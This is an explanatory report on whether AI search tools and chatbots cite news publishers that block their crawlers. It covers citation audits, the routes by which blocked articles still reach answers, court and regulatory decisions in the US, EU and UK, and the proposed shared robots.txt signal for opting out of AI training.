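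Perplexity's search tools identified some articles from publishers that blocked its crawlers, according to *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools that February. It gave each tool passages from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. But Perplexity Pro, the paid version, correctly identified nearly a third of 90 passages from publishers that blocked Perplexity's crawlers. The free version identified all ten from National Geographic, which blocked Perplexity, kept the articles behind a paywall and had no deal with the company.

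This doesn't prove that Perplexity crawled those pages. The researchers chose passages for which Google listed the original article among its first three results, so Perplexity might have relied on a search engine's listing. They also ran each query only once, and the tools have changed a great deal since.

Perplexity told Press Gazette that it respects robots.txt and had changed its agreements with outside crawlers so that they respect it too. OpenAttribution's *LLM Citation Compliance Report* (2026) provides some support for this. In May 2026, only six of 5,764 citations from Perplexity's developer interface led to sites that blocked its bots. The prompts covered shopping, travel and other subjects as well as news, so the result doesn't show that Perplexity has stopped citing the BBC or the Times.

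Publishers can't block Grok by name, because xAI hasn't published a name for its crawler. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by the security company DataDome in which one request to Grok produced 16 visits from 12 IP addresses. None of the visitors identified itself as Grok or xAI.

### How a blocked site can still be cited

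The simplest explanation for a blocked site appearing in chatbot answers is that it blocked the AI company's training crawler but not its search crawler. OpenAttribution collected 24,127 citations from the developer interfaces of four AI companies and compared each one with the cited site's robots.txt file. Of OpenAI's citations, 14.5% led to sites that block GPTBot, its training crawler, but only 1.1% led to sites that block OAI-SearchBot, its search crawler. For Anthropic, 14.4% led to sites that block ClaudeBot and 2.4% to sites that block Claude-SearchBot. OpenAttribution calls all of these "violations", but most of the sites had refused training without blocking the search crawler.

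The 1.1% is far below the 69.9% that BuzzStream reported for OAI-SearchBot. OpenAttribution's data cover 6,798 sites of all kinds, while BuzzStream's cover only big news sites, which block more often. OpenAttribution's report is also inconsistent about Reddit. It says OpenAI never cited Reddit, but lists it first among the blocked sites that OpenAI and Google cited.

A chatbot can also rely on an outside search engine. Nero suggests that some AI products cite an article using only the title, URL and snippet from a search results page, without opening the article itself. The publisher's server would then record no visit, and no AI bot would have disobeyed the site's robots.txt file. Using another company's crawler, as Perplexity does, would have much the same effect.

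Copies on other sites give chatbots a third route to blocked articles. In the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT's crawler couldn't enter USA Today's site, so ChatGPT cited a copy of one of its articles on Yahoo News. Chatbots can also get the same news from other outlets' reports. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC stories. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of its answers, but they got 90.4% and 85.0% of the questions right. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers. The multiple-choice format made the questions easier, and average accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in a one-day test without the options. Even so, the BBC's block was much more effective at preventing citations than at keeping chatbots from learning the news.

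Paywalls don't reliably keep reporting out of chatbot answers either. For *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked four chatbots about 140 recent Canadian articles. The answers covered distinctive parts of the reporting for 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones, usually because the chatbots had found a free version elsewhere.

A licence can give a chatbot access to articles without crawling. ElBermawy reports that the Associated Press blocks every OpenAI bot but gets 80% of its citations from ChatGPT, which he attributes to the agency's OpenAI deal. He may be right, but FT Strategies found that the agency gave two of OpenAI's bots partial access, so some of those citations could have come from crawling. A licence also doesn't guarantee citations. Business Insider and Politico are both covered by their owner's OpenAI deal, but Business Insider ranks third among news publishers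 in ElBermawy's benchmark, while Politico has almost no citations.

Training data is unlikely to explain chatbots' links to recent articles. Bridgman and Owen turned off web search and asked models about 2,267 Canadian news stories. For events from before the models' training ended, 74% of answers showed at least some knowledge, but 92% of those answers gave no source. Accuracy fell sharply for later events. A newspaper's reporting can therefore appear in an answer through old training data, but the answer will seldom name the newspaper.

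The audits differ in which of these routes they can tell apart:

| Audit | What it can distinguish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| BuzzStream | Links to the blocked site from links to copies | Crawling, licences and outside search engines |
| Columbia Journalism Review | Original articles from copies, if the link works | Crawling from an outside search engine |
| IPPR | Products that cite the BBC from those that don't | A licence from open access |
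| Grossman and colleagues | Access through Google Search from access for Gemini | Why AI Overviews cite blocking sites less |
| ElBermawy | Differences between products for the same publisher | A licensed feed from crawling |
| *LLM Citation Compliance Report* | Blocks on training crawlers from blocks on search crawlers | Licences, except where they are publicly known |
| Suzgun and colleagues | BBC pages from other outlets, and live search from earlier training | Why Grok can reach the BBC |
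| Bridgman and Owen | Live search from earlier training | Blocked sites from open ones, as they didn't compare robots.txt rules |

None of them can reliably detect the use of an outside search engine. That would require the AI company's records, or a publisher's server logs matched to particular answers. A missing citation also doesn't prove a chatbot didn't visit a page. According to *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Perplexity's Sonar model visits about ten relevant pages for each query and cites only three or four.

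### Whether blocking retrieval bots costs visibility

In January, BuzzStream warned that sites that block retrieval bots don't appear in AI products' live answers and miss potential visitors. In March, Nero argued that blocking makes little difference to citations. The January warning is more accurate for ChatGPT, which left out both the BBC and the Times.

BuzzStream's list of retrieval bots is a poor guide to whether blocked sites appear in other products' answers. It leaves out Google-Extended, and blocking the four bots it names doesn't affect AI Overviews or Grok. Blocking Perplexity's bots didn't keep the BBC or the Times out of Perplexity's answers in the IPPR and Goodie data.

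A 2026 study by Yu-Kai Lin, which Liu cites, found that news sites fell in traffic rankings when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler, but not when they blocked its training crawler. Allowing the search crawler may still achieve little. The San Francisco Chronicle allowed the crawler, and the newspaper's owner, Hearst, had a deal with OpenAI. Yet in the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT identified only one of ten Chronicle articles and did not link to it.

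## What courts, regulators and standards bodies have decided

In the US, a federal judge has ruled that ignoring a site's robots.txt file doesn't break the law against bypassing digital locks. In the EU, a publisher's refusal can end a company's legal permission to copy its pages. In the UK, the competition authority has required Google to let publishers refuse AI uses that they could prevent through robots.txt only by also blocking Google's search crawler.

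### The American ruling

Ziff Davis owns more than 45 publications and internet brands, including CNET, IGN, Mashable and PCMag. It sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that GPTBot had copied its articles even though the sites' robots.txt files disallowed the bot. It accused OpenAI of copyright infringement and of violating section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD.

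Ziff Davis had to show both that robots.txt controls access and that OpenAI circumvented it. Stein (2025), a federal judge in New York, rejected both arguments on 15 December in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Under the statute, a measure controls access if visitors ordinarily need to apply some information or process, with the owner's authority, to get in. A password meets that definition, but robots.txt doesn't because a crawler can fetch the page by ignoring the file. Stein compared it to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". He also found that OpenAI hadn't circumvented anything, since the law requires an act comparable to decrypting a file or hacking into a computer.

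Ziff Davis relied on a 2007 case in which a Pennsylvania court had treated robots.txt as a technological measure. Stein found that case unusual because the file had stopped people from viewing archived pages in the Wayback Machine. The Pennsylvania court had warned against applying its finding to robots.txt files in general.

Before Stein ruled, Ziff Davis had asked to file a more detailed complaint. The new complaint alleged that reputable companies set their bots to obey robots.txt by default, and that OpenAI had reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the file after employees found that compliance hindered their work. Stein refused the request on 18 December because the new version would fail too. He reasoned that even if Ziff Davis's allegations were true, the file stops a bot only if its operator has chosen to make it comply.

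The court has not found that OpenAI did any of this, because at this stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. GPTBot obeyed full refusals in the two academic log studies, but those studies covered other websites and can't show what happened on Ziff Davis's sites.

The ruling doesn't decide whether OpenAI infringed copyright by training on the articles. OpenAI hadn't asked Stein to dismiss that claim, and he let several other claims go ahead. The law professor Eric Goldman writes in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that the decision depends on the wording of section 1201, so it leaves open whether ignoring robots.txt could count as trespass or break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Goldman thinks the comparison with a lawn sign weakens such claims a little, and would cite it if he were a scraper. There are few other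 precedents. His search of a legal database found only 17 cases that mention robots.txt or robot exclusion.

American courts may give more protection to barriers that a server enforces. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an August ruling in Reddit's case against SerpApi, which sells data scraped from search results. The court treated SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping scrapers out of those results, as an access control under section 1201(a) because it blocks access to content. The court let Reddit pursue a claim that SerpApi trafficked in tools for getting around SearchGuard.

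A network-level block is more like SearchGuard than like robots.txt. If a scraper gets past one by posing as an ordinary browser, the publisher might therefore have a claim under section 1201 that it wouldn't have if the scraper had only ignored robots.txt. But neither ruling concerned a news site's network-level block, and both came early in their cases.

### The European opt-out

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material), including for profit. This exception doesn't apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means", so a company then needs a licence or another exception to mine the work. Publishers can't opt out of the exception in Article 3, which covers scientific research by research organisations.

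The directive doesn't define "machine-readable", and courts in Hamburg have disagreed about what it means. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit that compiles datasets of image links and captions, for downloading one of his photographs in 2021. The photo was on a stock agency's website, whose terms of use, written in ordinary English, barred automated programs. In 2024 the regional court ruled for LAION under the research exception, but suggested in passing that ordinary language might count as machine-readable, since AI can now understand it. The higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and held that he hadn't shown that software could interpret such a statement automatically in 2021.

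The appeal ruling gives publishers a good reason not to rely on their terms of use alone. A rule in robots.txt is more likely to count as machine-readable, because crawlers have read the file automatically since the 1990s. But the rule may reserve less than the publisher intended. A publisher that adds a rule against GPTBot is asking one bot not to fetch pages, without mentioning data mining or any other company. A rival company could argue that the publisher had reserved no rights against it.

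*Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026) offers a way to separate these problems. Vaughan works for the Common Crawl Foundation, which has a stake in the answer because it copies so much of the web. The paper's two main criteria are that a program can parse a statement and can interpret it. By these criteria, any crawler can parse a rule against GPTBot, but it is much less clear that a program should interpret the rule as a refusal of all data mining.

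Publishers can protect themselves by stating their refusal in several ways. The IPTC recommended thirteen techniques in March 2026, including plain-language statements, tags on individual pages, notices embedded in PDF files and blocking at the firewall. The advice is sensible because nobody yet knows which techniques a court will accept, but following it is a lot of work for a small newsroom.

The EU's AI Act also requires companies that make general-purpose AI models to have a policy for respecting Article 4 reservations. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to following the machine-readable preferences that websites express. Most of the largest American and European model companies have signed it. Alissa Cooper, a former chair of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), explains the code's role in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out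 Really Means* (2026).

The code names robots.txt, as defined in the IETF's 2022 standard. A signatory whose training crawler ignores the file is therefore breaking both its own published policy and a commitment it made to show compliance with EU law. The commitment covers crawling for data mining and model training, so it probably does little to restrict ChatGPT-User and other fetchers that open pages for live answers.

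### The UK's requirement for Google

In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to set rules for Google's search business. The CMA then consulted on whether Google should give websites more control over AI search features. Google replied in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that this was "a complex topic", since such controls could change what searchers see and how easily they find particular sites.

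PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reports that by March 2026 Google had told the CMA it was developing an opt-out. In June the CMA made the opt-out a binding requirement. ConfigDeck's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* reports that Google must let publishers withhold their content from AI search features and AI model training, without penalizing them in search rankings.

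Google announced its new setting that same week. Engadget reported in *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results* that the company would test it with a small group of British site owners before offering it worldwide. The worldwide release came on 31 August, so American newspapers now have the setting too, although it isn't certain that the earlier British requirement led Google to offer it outside the UK.

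The setting is in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. A site that opts out no longer appears in AI Mode or AI Overviews, including the AI Overviews in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Google also stops using the site's pages as sources for those answers. An owner who has registered part of a site separately can choose a different setting for that part, so a newspaper could keep its recipes in AI Overviews and withhold its news.

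Before this, a publisher that wanted to stay out of AI Overviews had to either limit its extracts in ordinary results too or leave Google Search. Leaving could also reduce its visibility elsewhere. Fox (2026) explains in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* that blocking Googlebot also blocks the search engine Brave, which Claude uses for web searches. Neil Vogel of People Inc., who wanted his company's articles out of AI Overviews but still needed Google's traffic, can now keep them out without giving up that traffic.

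Google-Extended is still useful because it applies to Gemini, which the new setting doesn't mention. A publisher can refuse to appear in either AI Overviews or Gemini's answers, or both.

It is less clear whether the new setting stops Google from training its search AI on a publisher's articles. Google says the setting controls which sites appear in AI features and help ground their answers. But if ConfigDeck's summary is right, the CMA's requirement covers training as well. The difference matters because a Google executive testified in 2025 that the search division could train on pages whose publishers had opted out of AI training.

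Publishers have had trouble estimating what they would lose by opting out. OSnews quotes Google's warning that a site that opts out will get no "traffic or impressions" from these features. In June, Southern (2026) pointed out in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* that Google wasn't giving publishers the click data they would need to decide. Search Console's new reports showed how often a site appeared in AI features but not how many readers clicked through. That may be one reason so few sites seem to have used the setting.

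The setting also makes publishers' policies harder to study. Publishers make this choice in Search Console rather than in robots.txt, so a newspaper could withdraw from AI Overviews without changing its result in BuzzStream's count or any of the other surveys.

### The IETF's attempt to agree on terms

The IETF set up the AI Preferences working group in January 2025 to give websites a standard way to say how AI companies may use their content. Cooper writes that the EU's work on its code of practice was part of the reason. The group seemed close to finishing in June 2025, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). More than a year later, it still has only drafts.

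The group wants websites to be able to refuse a use, such as AI training, without naming every bot that might collect pages for it. Low Entropy, a blog by Martin Thomson, who co-edits one of the drafts, describes the advantages. Site owners would no longer need to know what each crawler is for, and their preferences would also apply to crawlers that don't exist yet. A company could fetch a page once and have each product check whether it may use the copy. But a short list of standard terms can't express everything a publisher might want.

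The working group has adopted two drafts as the basis for its work. One defines the terms, and the other explains how to attach them to a website, for example in robots.txt. Keller and Thomson published the latest version of the definitions, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026), in September. The August version, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), carried a warning that none of its contents reflected the group's consensus.

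Cooper reports that the group is close to a definition of AI training and has provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search. It is still arguing about a broader category that would cover grounding and other uses of content after training. The outcome matters a lot to publishers because chatbots use grounding to include current reporting in their answers.

### The shared training signal

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a separate proposal to the IETF. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would honour it. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, keeps the existing format of robots.txt and puts the name of a use where the name of a bot would normally go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

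```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

A site with this group of rules refuses AI training on all its pages except those in the press kit, because the rule with the longest matching path takes precedence, as usual.

The group doesn't ask any bot to stay away. OpenAI's search crawler, for example, could still fetch every article, but OpenAI would have to keep those articles out of training. In that respect the signal works like Google-Extended, except that several companies have agreed to read it.

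Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a wildcard (asterisk) group never matches the new name, `__usage_ai-training`. A crawler with no group of its own follows the wildcard group, but the new name isn't a crawler, and under the draft it doesn't inherit those rules. This protects publishers, because many newspapers have a wildcard group that closes only a few folders, such as account pages. If the new name inherited that group, a company could treat the rest of the site as open to training, even though the owner had never considered the question.

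Under the same rule, a broad refusal doesn't count as an objection to training in the new system. The Wall Street Journal's wildcard rule refuses every bot that isn't on its list, but the list includes search engines' crawlers. Unless the Journal adds the new group, its file won't contain a shared preference about training on the pages those crawlers collect.

A file without the new group contains no shared preference for or against training, but its existing rules against particular bots still apply. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* confirms that the signal won't replace the company's current controls, so a newspaper's existing block on GPTBot remains in place. Sasson advises publishers to add the group now, since nothing already in their files will count as a shared preference. They would be unwise to delete their old rules before each company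 starts honouring the new signal.

### What the four companies have promised

| Company | Start date | What the signal will refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Has started building support; gave no date for finishing | AI training |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training of its generative AI models |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training of Gemini models, and grounding in Gemini |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | AI training; grounding has a separate setting |

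Accounts differ on whether Anthropic already honours the signal. Rijo quotes a message of 30 October in which Kelley wrote that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft" but didn't say when it would be live. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) has an illustration in which one of four timelines, presumably Anthropic's, reads "now". Kelley's message is better evidence than the illustration, but it shows only that work had begun by 30 October, not that Anthropic was already applying the signal in full to the pages ClaudeBot crawls. A publisher that wants to refuse Anthropic today should keep its rule against ClaudeBot.

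Google will treat the signal as a block on Google-Extended, which covers both training and grounding. A newspaper that uses it to refuse training may also disappear from Gemini's answers. Gemini cited none of the 21 popular publishers that Grossman and colleagues found blocking Google-Extended, so the effect could be substantial. It would matter most in the UK, where BuzzStream found that only 29% of big news sites block Google-Extended. Many of the others could disappear from Gemini's answers by adding a line that the other three companies apply only to training.

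*One Signal, Three Decisions* (Phillips, 2026) reports that a site may keep its place in Gemini's answers if it explicitly sets a rule for Google-Extended. But Google-Extended doesn't separate grounding from training, so a rule that allows one would presumably allow the other. Google has yet to publish its final documentation, so it may be too early for publishers to rely on this approach.

Microsoft plans to give publishers more choice through separate settings for training and grounding, according to *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026). A publisher could refuse training and still let Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, cite its articles. It could also allow grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the grounding services that Microsoft supplies to other companies. None of these choices affects a site's ordinary Bing ranking,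 though refusing grounding can make it less visible in AI answers.

Until now, publishers have used two page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, to limit Microsoft's AI uses. Some accounts of when these tags stop working are confusing because Microsoft has set several dates:

- On 15 December 2026, eligible sites that use the old tags get temporary grounding settings in Bing Webmaster Tools, Microsoft's equivalent of Search Console.
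- On 1 February 2027, Microsoft begins to honour the new preferences as it crawls pages.
- By 1 March 2027, sites that use the old tags must set new preferences if they want to keep their restrictions.
- On 30 September 2027, the temporary grounding settings expire.

The old tags stop affecting AI uses on 1 March, and the temporary replacement ends on 30 September. A publisher that used the tags years ago and forgot about them could lose its protection without changing anything on its site.

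### The case for the signal and the objections to it

The companies mainly argue that the signal saves publishers work. OpenAI points out that site owners have had to identify individual crawlers and write separate rules for every provider. The surveys of news sites support this argument, since some publishers blocked crawler names that Anthropic no longer used and others misspelled the names of bots. A single name for AI training wouldn't go out of date each time a company replaced a crawler.

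Kelley's proposal could also work sooner than the IETF group's method. The group's draft adds a new kind of line to robots.txt, and Sasson notes that Google's software discards lines it doesn't recognise. Kelley's uses only the User-Agent, Allow and Disallow lines that crawlers already understand. Cooper, who is critical of much of the announcement, considers this the proposal's key advantage.

The signal may have some legal value in Europe too, because a rule that explicitly refuses AI training is much closer to an express reservation under Article 4 than a request that GPTBot not fetch a page. No court has yet ruled on this. In the US, under Stein's reasoning, the signal would not be an access control, just as the rest of robots.txt is not, because a company could still ignore it.

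Cooper mainly objects that the signal covers only training. She argues that Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire web search market, could have made it simple for a site to allow search while refusing AI training. The IETF group's provisional definition of search was available to them. Grounding has no shared rule either, even though the industry has shifted its attention from training models to using them. Only Google applies the signal to grounding, and only for Gemini.

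The default also favours AI companies. Under this system, they may treat a site's pages as available for training if the site hasn't objected, unless another rule prevents it. A large publisher can easily add three lines to its robots.txt file, but a local newspaper with no technical staff may never hear that it needs to. Robots.txt has always left every page open unless the owner closes it, but the convention was originally for search engines, which sent readers back to the sites they crawled.

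The draft ties each preference to paths on the publisher's own website, so it doesn't cover copies that other sites have republished or data brokers have sold. It doesn't remove anything from existing models or datasets either. Only four companies have made these promises, and they don't include Meta or Amazon, whose bots made the most visits in 51Degrees' data.

Compliance is voluntary, and Phillips notes that publishers cannot verify it, just as they cannot with Google-Extended. According to the IETF's page for Kelley's proposal, the organisation has not endorsed the draft, which has "no formal standing" in the standards process. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and people submit more than a thousand a year. Kelley's draft expires on 3 May 2027 unless someone updates it.

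Cooper thinks the lack of official status may not matter if the largest companies adopt the signal and enough websites use it, because it would then become the usual method. The AI Preferences group may still adopt the draft or merge it into its own. Formal approval could matter in Europe, because companies that signed the AI code committed to follow robots.txt and any later version of the standard that the IETF shows to be workable. If such a version included the signal, signatories that made no announcement in October would also have reason to follow it.
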